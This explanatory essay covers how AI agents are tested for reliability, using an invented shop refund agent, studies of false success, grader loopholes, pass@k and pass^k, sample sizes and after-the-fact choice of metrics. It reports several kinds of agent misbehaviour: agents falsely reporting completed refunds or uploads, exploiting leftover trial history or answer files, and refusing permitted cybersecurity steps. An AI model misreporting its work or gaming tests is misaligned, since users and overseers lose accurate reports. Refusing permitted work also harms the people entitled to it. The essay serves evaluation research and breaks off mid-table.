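# Building the Tests Before Claiming Reliability: Evidence, Reporting and After-the-Fact Justification in AI Agent Development

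## How an agent is tested and how a test result becomes a public claim

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and changing things outside itself. For example, an agent can look up a shop's order, apply the returns policy and refund the customer, whereas a chatbot can explain the policy. Companies now use agents to write code, deal with customers and draft legal documents. Developers tell the public how dependable these agents are, usually with a percentage. The percentage may come from a benchmark, a published set of tasks with scoring rules, or from the developer's own test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, despite known limits in what benchmarks measure.

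Should developers have a sound way to measure an agent's reliability before they make claims about it? What goes wrong when the claim or the result comes first? Is there a separate reason to write the tests before building the agent?

### A refund agent for a shop

An online shop that wants an agent to handle refunds might take a language model from a developer and wrap it in software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, a memory of the conversation, and tools to look up orders, read the policy, issue refunds and send emails. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing both at once. A new scaffold can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

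To test the agent, the shop needs a second piece of software, the evaluation harness, which gives the agent tasks, records what it does, grades it and adds up the scores. A task is one test case. For example, a customer called Mara bought a kettle twelve days ago, it arrived cracked, and the policy entitles her to a €40 refund. A trial is one attempt at the task, and the shop runs several because a model's output varies between runs. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and error. The outcome is the state of the environment after the trial, which here means the shop's database. The grader is the rule, program, model or person that scores the attempt.

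Now suppose the refund tool times out. The agent's last message to Mara reads "Refund issued: €40", but the database has no record of a refund. A grader that checks the message passes the trial, while one that queries the database fails it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents report an action that had not taken place, which it calls false success. It covers 9,876 recorded trials of simulated customer service in which a program had checked the final database. In the retail tasks, agents failed 895 of 4,029 trials, and 47% of those failures ended in false success, or roughly one retail trial in ten. Advani sorted the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200, so the count is rough but usable. The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for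 one of the Qwen models. It was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though that figure comes from a single domain with 15 cases.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports a case even closer to Mara's, from an experiment with deliberately sabotaged tasks. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a shop return, received a forged success response from the network and declared the task complete at step five without checking the order status. Four of the six text-based agents in the experiment ended nearly all their sabotaged runs by declaring the task complete, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. Because the experimenters sabotaged the tasks, these figures don't measure everyday failure rates.

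Coding agents produce the same mismatch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the project's main repository, but the request it was working on drew from a contributor's separate copy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users, classified 679 of the reports (10.3%) as agents misstating what they had done. People who post complaints are a poor sample of all users, so the study shows that the problem occurs outside benchmarks but is weak evidence of how common it is.

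The invented shop resembles a real test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which uses a mock retailer with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a policy document and 15 tools, and a second language model plays the customer from a script the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed.

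### From the run to the announcement

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, divides this kind of testing into three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The development team has to make decisions in each part.

Somebody picks the tasks. Say there are 50, of which 40 call for a refund and 10 for a refusal. How many of the customers should be pushy? Kirgis and colleagues took 13 tasks from τ-bench's airline set in which the simulated passenger presses the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had looked about equal on the benchmark's consistency score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave way roughly four times as often. A shop that wrote only polite customers into its tasks would never find that out. The International Network for Advanced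 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, asks evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they develop or run anything, partly because a precise definition limits what they can later claim. (The guidance leaves agent tests formally out of scope, while noting that many of its practices apply to them.)

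Someone has to choose how a test is graded, and checking the database is mostly safer than reading messages, but it can pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of those tasks ask for things the policy forbids, and a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. In the invented shop, the do-nothing agent would pass 10 of the 50 tasks. Yao and colleagues had already warned that a pass might not be sufficient to show success, since an agent can issue a return that the customer never confirmed.

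Using another language model to judge the transcript has a different weakness. Advani tried five models as judges, with several sets of instructions, and the best combination scored 0.64 at telling false success from real success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges gave weight to confident closing language, which is also what misled Mara. NIST bases the validity of a measurement on the evaluator's intent, so a pass through an unintended loophole invalidates the test even if the model broke no rule in its instructions.

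Someone has to decide how many trials to run and how each one starts. The shop runs four trials per task, 200 in all. Each trial should start from a clean environment. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history left by earlier trials.

The payment server failed in 20 of the 200 trials. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a check, run before any scoring, that looks for hard errors and login failures so that evaluators don't mistake a broken environment for the agent's behaviour. The check is sensible but takes judgement, because Mara's timeout could be a broken trial or a realistic problem that a shop needs to know how its agent will handle. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, say that whether to exclude affected records, fill in missing values or carry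 on with incomplete data depends on the goals of the analysis. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, allowed three treatments for "spurious" failures, meaning easily fixable ones that reflect no real limit of the model. Evaluators could count the run as a success, patch the individual failure, or repair the cause and run again, and each choice can give a different score.

Evaluators can also remove whole tasks from a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks: nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. With those tasks removed, the average chance that an agent would pass the same task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents. The removals were justified, but the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and such a search will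 mostly find flaws that lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found undeserved passes in the same benchmark, which raise scores. Finding flaws of that kind requires examining successes.

Someone then averages the results. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 trials left the database in the correct state, 20 broke, and 30 failed, with the agent reporting success anyway in 14 of those 30. Suppose also that 27 tasks succeeded on all four trials and 47 succeeded at least once. The shop now has several figures to choose from.

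| What the shop counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Trials passed, with broken trials counted as failures | 75% |
| Trials passed, with broken trials left out | 83% |
| The same, but with a grader that reads only the closing message | 91% |
| Tasks passed at least once in four trials | 94% |
| Tasks passed on all four trials | 54% |

The last two rows are examples of the measures specialists call pass@k and pass^k. Only the 91% figure results from a mistake. The other four are correct but measure different things, and the relevant one for a buyer who wants to let the agent deal with customers unsupervised is 54%.

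A test result also needs to be compared with something, such as the results of last month's version, a rival's agent or the shop's own staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants everything under comparison to be scored identically, but it is less strict about instructions, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly reveal little about what that model could do. So whoever runs the comparison also decides how much effort to put into the instructions for each model.

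Finally, someone in marketing writes "Our agent gets nine refunds in ten right." The sentence omits the 20 broken trials, the grader, the list of tasks and any margin of error. Mara will read it as a statement about her kettle. Kirgis and colleagues divide the move from a test score to such a conclusion into separate inferences, from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from capability to safe deployment. Any of these can fail while the others hold.

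### Which came first

The shop could have taken these decisions at different times relative to the result and the announcement.

- It announces nine in ten before anyone has tested the agent, and builds a test later, if at all.
- It runs a test, announces the result in good faith, and afterwards discovers that the grader read only the closing messages.
- It runs the 200 trials, looks down the table, picks the 94% and presents it as the measure it had always meant to use.
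- It writes down the tasks, the grader, the rule for broken trials and a pass mark, say 80% of tasks on all four trials. Then it runs the test and publishes whatever comes out.

Picking the 94% is post hoc justification, which means choosing the grounds, measure or threshold for a claim after seeing the result and presenting them as if they had been chosen beforehand. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. This was not post hoc justification, even though the measure changed after the result, because Anthropic gives both scores and the reasons for the change. Writing everything down first doesn't guarantee a sound test, since a shop can commit in advance to a bad grader.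 Mara can't tell any of these histories apart, because she sees only one sentence with one number in it.

"Test first" can also mean writing tests before building an agent or before making public claims about it. One team might build its agent, let staff use it for some months, turn their complaints into tasks, set the pass mark, and only then run the test and publish. Another might write its tasks before any agent code, adjust the agent against them for half a year, and then publish its score on those same tasks. Although the second team wrote its tests before building, its score would still overstate the agent's ability. Anthropic recommends writing tests for abilities the agent does not yet have, a practice called evaluation-driven development, and argues for it mainly as a way to build better products. Whether that argument is right does not determine what anyone is entitled to tell the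 public.

### Exploring and confirming

The shop that tuned its agent for half a year mistakenly used the same set of tasks for both exploratory and confirmatory testing. Exploratory testing is used to find out what goes wrong or what to ask, while confirmatory testing checks a claim that someone has already specified.

Dubois and colleagues give a good example of exploration. They ran an agent ten times on each of 40 cybersecurity tasks, noticed that it did worse than expected, and read some transcripts. In several, the agent had refused key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Searching for words like "sorry" found only a few such cases because models phrase refusals in many ways, so the researchers needed a better detector. They probably could not have planned all these steps before reading any transcripts. They also hold that exploration alone does not provide rigorous evidence,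 and that systematic statistical analysis has to follow.

Suppose the refund shop's staff read transcripts, see that the agent mishandles gift cards, rewrite its instructions and run the 50 tasks again. The score rises, partly because the agent is better and partly because the instructions now fit these 50 tasks. The shop cannot tell from the score how much each contributed, so it needs to test the agent on fresh tasks. METR (2024) had evaluators tune on development tasks before running the model on a separate test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-way split as a starting point: two to five tasks for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% that evaluators do not look at until the final run. The network counts tuning on the tasks used for the reported score among the most common and consequential mistakes.

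For a shop with 50 tasks, that leaves 10 to 15 to support the claim. With twelve, a different outcome on one task changes the result by about eight percentage points, so the shop must either write many more tasks or make a much weaker claim. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, as stated in the guidance, and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

Even a clean split leaves room for selective checking. The same guidance tells evaluators to confirm in small early runs that results fall broadly in the expected range, and to investigate large departures from others' published scores. These checks catch misconfigured servers, but evaluators may not search for bugs after a pleasing score as they would after a disappointing one. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell which searches took place. Preregistration, a dated public record of the question, method and analysis made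 before the data exist, would let the outsider check.

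## What a reliability claim says and how much testing it needs

The shop's claim "Our agent gets nine refunds in ten right" is an average. A buyer can't tell from it which refunds go wrong, or whether Mara would get the same answer if she asked twice. Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply that definition to AI and hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence.

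Changing the definition of failure can change a score substantially. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday assistant tasks. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for four friends using a folder of saved web pages, messages and receipts, and name the files that settled the budget and the timing. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Most of the others failed because they left out a required file name. The success rate on this task is therefore 98% or 29%, depending on whether a missing file name counts as a failure. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole benchmark without its criteria on sources and out-of-date information, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. Both definitions are defensible, because some users need only the right restaurant, while others also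 need the file names to check the agent's work.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and count it as a success when an agent stops and asks for help because it lacks grounds for an answer. By that standard, a refund agent that skips the identity check would fail even if it happened to be talking to the real customer. A grader that only compares databases would pass it.

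Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the engineering definition can carry over to agents yet, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list the requests an open-ended agent will meet, and the surrounding software and users keep changing. They therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour instead of estimating a probability of failure-free operation. Pan and colleagues think the established methods still work once engineers reinterpret some terms, for example by counting exposure in tool calls or task-hours. How much this disagreement matters depends on the agent. A shop with a refund agent has a written policy and can sample last month's requests, which is enough to define failure and conditions and to estimate a probability. The developer of an agent that browses the whole web has no comparable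 set of requests to sample, so a single percentage for that agent means little outside the benchmark that produced it.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and accuracy is the share of trials it gets right. Suppose two refund agents each get 80% of trials right. One always fails the same ten of the shop's 50 tasks, all of them about gift cards, so the shop can send those tasks to its staff. The other fails each task one time in five, so the shop can't avoid the failures by sending one kind of task to staff.

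Rabanser and colleagues devised twelve metrics to tell agents like these apart. The metrics cover four dimensions of reliability drawn from safety practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each of T tasks several times, works out the share of successes p for each task, and averages over the tasks:

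C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if it succeeds in all five trials or fails in all five. Four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. In the refund shop, 27 tasks succeeded on all four trials and three never did, so 30 tasks score 1. Suppose six of the other 20 succeeded three times, ten succeeded twice and four succeeded once. The ten that succeeded twice score 0 and the other ten score 0.25 each, so C = (30 + 2.5)/50 = 0.65. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order and the cost of each run.

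A poor agent can score well on outcome consistency, because constant failure scores as well as constant success. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public results page for the study, lists one agent with an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another with an accuracy of 71.1% and a consistency of 0.71. This is partly because outcome consistency can never fall below (2a − 1)² for an agent with accuracy a, so an agent that nearly always fails automatically gets a fairly high score, as does one that nearly always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly so.

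Robustness is an agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions relative to its normal accuracy. The disturbances are faults such as timeouts, format changes such as renamed database fields, and reworded requests such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability is how well an agent's reported confidence predicts its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence for every refund and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the shop decide which refunds to check. The study's predictability score is based on the mean squared gap between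 confidence and outcome, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

Safety, in this narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate constraint because the harm that matters most is rare, and an average hides rare events. Take an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does the worst category of harm in 1% of its runs. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. ShellBench's results support the separation. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. Some of those failures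 did no direct harm, because under several of the safety criteria an answer also fails if it doesn't mention the point at issue.

### What 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after a check for errors. Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model searched the transcripts for rule violations.

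Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Nearly all the agents handled timeouts and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when a request was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

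Calibration improved in recent models, but on the airline tasks most agents' confidence did not usefully distinguish failed trials from successful ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, confidence would be little help to a shop that planned to have staff check only the refunds for which the agent reported low confidence.

Overall reliability scores for the agents on Princeton's page range only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The agent that fails five tasks in six has a reliability score of 0.69, so a developer who described it as "69% reliable" would badly mislead the public. Robustness makes up a third of the index, and all 15 agents already score at least 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to rise. The slow growth of the overall score is therefore weaker evidence than the low outcome consistency that feeds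 into it.

The researchers name further limits. They used two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, their choice of metrics was partly subjective, and a language model judged safety. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. In the preprint, a mistake in the outcome-consistency formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as two in five. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and it was fixed. The Princeton team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory and from copies online, and blocked both. After these corrections, and with newer models added, the team reports the same broad trend.

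Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability testing would be redundant for an agent capable enough never to fail, but argue that current agents are far from that. Later results support this, at least for everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in ShellBench and still failed more than a third of its attempts.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k trials is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding in all k is pᵏ. Averaging these chances over all the tasks in a test gives pass@k and pass^k, the measures behind the shop's 94% and 54%. The two are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can ever do, and pass^k falls towards the share it always does.

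Pass@k suits work in which someone can discard the bad attempts. For example, a programmer can run three versions of a patch against a sound set of tests and keep the one that works. The shop can't do this with Mara's refund. She makes a single request, so her chance of success is closer to the average over trials. The shop handles the same kinds of request all week, so pass^k matters to it.

Koc and colleagues measured both in November 2026. They ran 12 models in up to five scaffolds (which they call harnesses) at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at every combination. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, averaged over scaffolds and effort levels, alongside the results the same average would produce if every task were equally hard for the model.

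| GPT-6 Astra | Measured | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| Three successes in three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Cubing Astra's average success rate of 62.5% gives about 24%, half the measured 48.8% of cases in which it passed all three attempts. The gap arises because Astra's failures cluster in certain tasks. It failed all three attempts in 24.9% of cases. The remaining 26.3% had mixed results, with about half of the attempts succeeding. Differences between the scaffolds can't account for the gap, since cubing each scaffold's average and then averaging the results still gives about 25%.

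Clustering helps a buyer much more if they can find out which tasks belong to which group. It also means that nobody can work out pass^k from an average. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% of single attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.4%, yet each passed all three attempts 19.4% of the time. Results also depend on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's rate of passing all three attempts ranged from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex, so a claim about the model that doesn't name the scaffold could refer to any rate in that range.

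Some of the mixed results may come from the grader. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Such errors especially affect a measure that counts a task as passed only if every attempt succeeds. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of good work, a flawless agent would pass all three attempts on only 86% of tasks.

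### How many clean trials a claim needs

Three successes in three trials is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails a task one time in ten will pass all three trials 73% of the time. How many trials without a failure would justify claiming that an agent fails less than 1% of the time?

If an agent fails at a rate f and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, an agent would get through 50 trials cleanly about 60% of the time, so 50 clean trials hardly count against that rate. The usual standard, 95% confidence, calls for enough trials that an agent failing at the rate f would come through cleanly no more than 5% of the time. That means (1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

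n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Claim | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 20 | 59 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of clean trials needed to support a claim at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the claimed failure rate. Fifty clean trials support only the claim that an agent fails less than about 5.8% of the time. For the refund shop that kept back twelve tasks for its final test, a perfect result on all twelve supports only a failure rate below about 22%. The shop could not claim on that evidence that its agent handles nine refunds in ten correctly.

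The test is also hard to pass. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs an agent with a failure rate far below the claimed limit, or a longer test that allows some failures.

Suppose the agent fails on trial 250. The shop might continue testing without changing the agent, since one failure is compatible with a failure rate below 1%. It would then need 473 trials in total with no other failure, but it has to choose this longer test at the start. If it plans for 299 clean trials and switches to 473 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing, above the 5% that the standard allows.

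If the shop repairs the agent instead, the 249 successes belong to a version it no longer uses, and the count starts again from zero on fresh tasks. This rule is strict, and engineers have reliability growth models that let them give earlier trials some credit, provided repairs behave as the model assumes. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, model or tool and retest the parts it affects. Developers can often identify those parts in conventional software, but this is much harder with an agent because its instructions affect every reply. A developer who wants to keep counting the old successes should have to show that the change could not have affected them.

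### What the count assumes

All these numbers are calculated as if trials were independent, but repeated trials of the same task are not. The correlation between such trials, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With m trials per task, a total of n trials provides roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. GPT-6 Astra's results in ShellBench imply a ρ of about 0.63. If the shop's agent were similar, 300 trials, six on each of its 50 tasks, would provide about as much information as 73 independent trials, and a result with no failures would support a failure rate below roughly 4%.

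For the same reason, a second agent that checks the first adds less reliability than you would get by multiplying their miss rates. Two agents that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses were independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together often enough to invalidate that calculation.

The tasks also have to come from real use, in about the same proportions as customers' requests. ShellBench comes closer to this than most benchmarks because its tasks derive from more than ten million real requests. But Koc and colleagues worked from the most common types of request and screened the finished tasks for difficulty, so Astra's 62.5% isn't the share of everyday requests it would handle correctly. A shop can do better by drawing tasks at random from its own records, at least until its customers or products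 change.

Test results support a reliability claim only if the system stays the same, including the model behind the developer's interface and the tools around it, and the grader catches the failures. If the grader misses half of them, 299 trials with no recorded failures support only a claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

The cost of running the agent is rarely the obstacle at these levels. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt with GPT-6 Astra costs $1.10, so 2,995 trials would cost about $3,300. Good tasks are scarcer than funding. ShellBench's 53,100 runs all use the same 100 tasks, each reviewed by four people besides its author.

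### Where testing runs out

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification, for example, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If the system changed during that time, the hours already flown might no longer count as evidence of its reliability.

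So the industries that make such claims support them with more than trials. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and nuclear engineers model how a plant can fail and estimate how likely each failure is. Agent developers have little of this to draw on. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody has yet classified the ways agents fail, or understands how training shapes their behaviour in use.

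Supporting a claim that an agent sends money to the wrong person less than once in a million refunds would take about three million trials without a failure. At ShellBench's prices, running the model would cost about $3.3 million, not including the cost of writing and grading the tasks. Records from daily use could provide the data more cheaply, but only if the shop counts every refund and finds every failure, including those that customers never report. Pan and colleagues observe that operators rarely record how much an AI system has been used, so they can list incidents but can't calculate the failure rate.

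To guard against the worst errors, the shop can put a limit in the payment system, outside the agent's control, that blocks any refund above €200 without staff approval. This is a better option than testing the agent for years. Pan and colleagues recommend independent gates of this kind, which an agent cannot waive. The limit doesn't make the agent less likely to refund the wrong customer, but it lets the shop tell the public how much a single mistake could cost. The shop can check that claim by testing a few lines of ordinary software.

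## Does it matter whether the test was fixed before the result?

Two teams test the same refund agent on the same 50 tasks, with four trials per task, and happen to get identical transcripts. Both report that the agent passed 83% of its trials. The early team wrote its rules on Monday and ran the trials on Tuesday. Under those rules, a program would check the shop's database, and any trial in which the payment server failed would not count. The late team also ran its trials on Tuesday, but it chose the same rules on Wednesday, after reading the transcripts. Is the evidence from the two teams equally good?

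The economist John Maynard Keynes would probably have said that the timing itself doesn't matter. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates the data it was built to fit and predicts any other data it fits. In a 1921 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people seldom announce a hypothesis in advance without some reason to believe it, and that this reason, not the date, makes the hypothesis stronger. By the same logic, Mara's chance of getting her €40 back is the same whichever team's report she reads, because the agent did the same things for both teams.

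Most buyers would still trust the early team more. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A result supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false.
2. If a team picked its measure to fit the result, it would probably have had a good result to report either way.
3. Readers can't see the picking.

If all three are right, readers should discount the late team's 83%, along with any other score whose history they don't know.

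What the late team did resembles what psychologists call HARKing, or "hypothesizing after the results are known." Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, used the term for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. The definition requires concealment, so a late team that puts Wednesday's date on its rules is not HARKing. In machine learning, according to Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, HARKing can mean trying several ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, or choosing the performance metric or the dataset after seeing the results.

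### How hard the test was to pass

The idea that a result must have been able to turn out badly is close to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity. A test of a claim is severe to the extent that the claim would be unlikely to pass if it were false. Fifty trials without a failure are a severe test of the claim that an agent fails less than one time in ten, because an agent that failed one time in ten would get through them only 0.5% of the time. They are a weak test of the claim that it fails less than one time in a hundred, because an agent that failed one time in a hundred would get through them more often than not. Support therefore comes in degrees, and the argument's first step oversimplifies by treating it as all or nothing.

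Severity also depends on how the team chose the measure. For example, an agent that has a 50% chance of getting each refund right scores about 50% on single attempts, but 94% if one success in four attempts is enough. A team that waits for the results before deciding how many attempts to allow could report 94% for this agent almost as easily as for a good one. The number would be correct, but it would hardly help a buyer tell the two apart.

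### When a measure chosen afterwards is still a fair test

A measure chosen to fit the data can sometimes still test something. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued otherwise about scientific models, holding that facts used to build a model had no chance of refuting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo replies that Giere confuses two things. A claim built from the data will fit whatever the data are, but that doesn't mean it would fit even if it were false. For example, a teacher who adds up a class's exam scores and divides by the number of students builds a claim about the average entirely from the data, and that claim could hardly be false.

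Mayo also uses a case in which scientists threw data away. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to see whether the sun bent their light as far as Einstein's theory required. Two sets of results supported Einstein, while a third, from Sobral in Brazil, went against him. The astronomers discarded the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate, because the reason for distrusting the images was itself something they could test. (Another philosopher, Robert Hudson, argues that the evidence about the mirror was weaker than that, and Mayo answers that the images were suspect enough to discard anyway.)

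She contrasts the teacher's case with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with later traits, such as nail-biting. Some of the correlations were high, but with so many pairs, a few were likely to be high by chance. Unlike the teacher, who had only one average to announce, the researchers could have announced any pair that happened to stand out.

The late team's rule about the payment server could resemble either the mirror case or the nail-biting case. Leaving out the 20 broken trials raised the score from 75% to 83%, so the team had a motive to adopt the rule. But anyone can check the server's own log to see whether it was down during those trials. They can also check whether the team dropped every trial during an outage, including any in which the agent tried again and succeeded. Dropping only the failures would mean the team chose by result, but if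 it dropped every trial during the outage, the log justifies the rule regardless of the score, and it matters little that the team thought of it on Wednesday.

Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, gives a general defence of some late hypotheses based on this kind of independence. He imagines a researcher who has students eat an apple a day for a week, measures various outcomes and finds that their mood improves. The researcher then searches the literature and learns that vitamin C is supposed to improve mood and that apples are rich in it. Together, these claims imply that apples should improve mood. The result prompted the hypothesis, but people can judge how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand without using the result. Rubin calls this post hoc prediction, and thinks readers can evaluate it properly even if the researcher misleads them about when the hypothesis was formed.

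Kerr had considered a similar defence and rejected it because of hindsight bias. Once people know a result, they may be unable to judge how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Rubin answers that scientists have to publish their reasons, and that readers can check those reasons however biased the researcher's private feelings were.

Rubin is right that a good reason stays good when someone finds it late, but the researcher in his example measured a variety of outcomes, which is a separate problem. If sleep had improved instead of mood, the researcher might well have found a respectable reason for that in the literature too. Measuring more outcomes doesn't make the mood hypothesis less plausible, but it makes finding some improvement to explain much more likely than finding an improvement in mood. A reader who doesn't know about the other outcomes will overrate the result. The same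 problem arises in agent development, because both pass@k and pass^k have respectable published rationales and a team can cite whichever suits its results.

### The best of ten

The more options a team has to choose from, the more its choice can distort the result. Suppose a team wants to show that a new version of its agent is better than last month's, and compares the two on ten measures, such as refunds completed, time taken and politeness. It counts the new version as better on a measure if two equally good versions would show so large a lead only one time in twenty (the 5% level). If the versions are equally good and the measures are independent, the chance that the new version counts as better on none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that the team can announce an improvement that doesn't exist.

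Measures taken from the same trials tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers the overall chance of a false success. If all ten were perfectly correlated, that chance would be 5% again. The team could also bring it back to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence on each measure, at the 0.5% level. A reader can make the same correction, but only if the team discloses that there were ten measures.

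Choosing among versions of the agent inflates the score itself. Suppose a team writes ten variants of the agent's instructions, and each variant would get 60% of such tasks right in the long run. The team runs each variant once on 100 tasks. By luck alone, a variant's score will vary around 60% with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Suppose ten equally good variants have independent scores with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The highest score will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 67 to 68% (60 + 1.54 × 4.9). There is a 22% chance that at least one variant reaches 70%.

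| Equally good variants tried | Average best score on 100 tasks | Average best score on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
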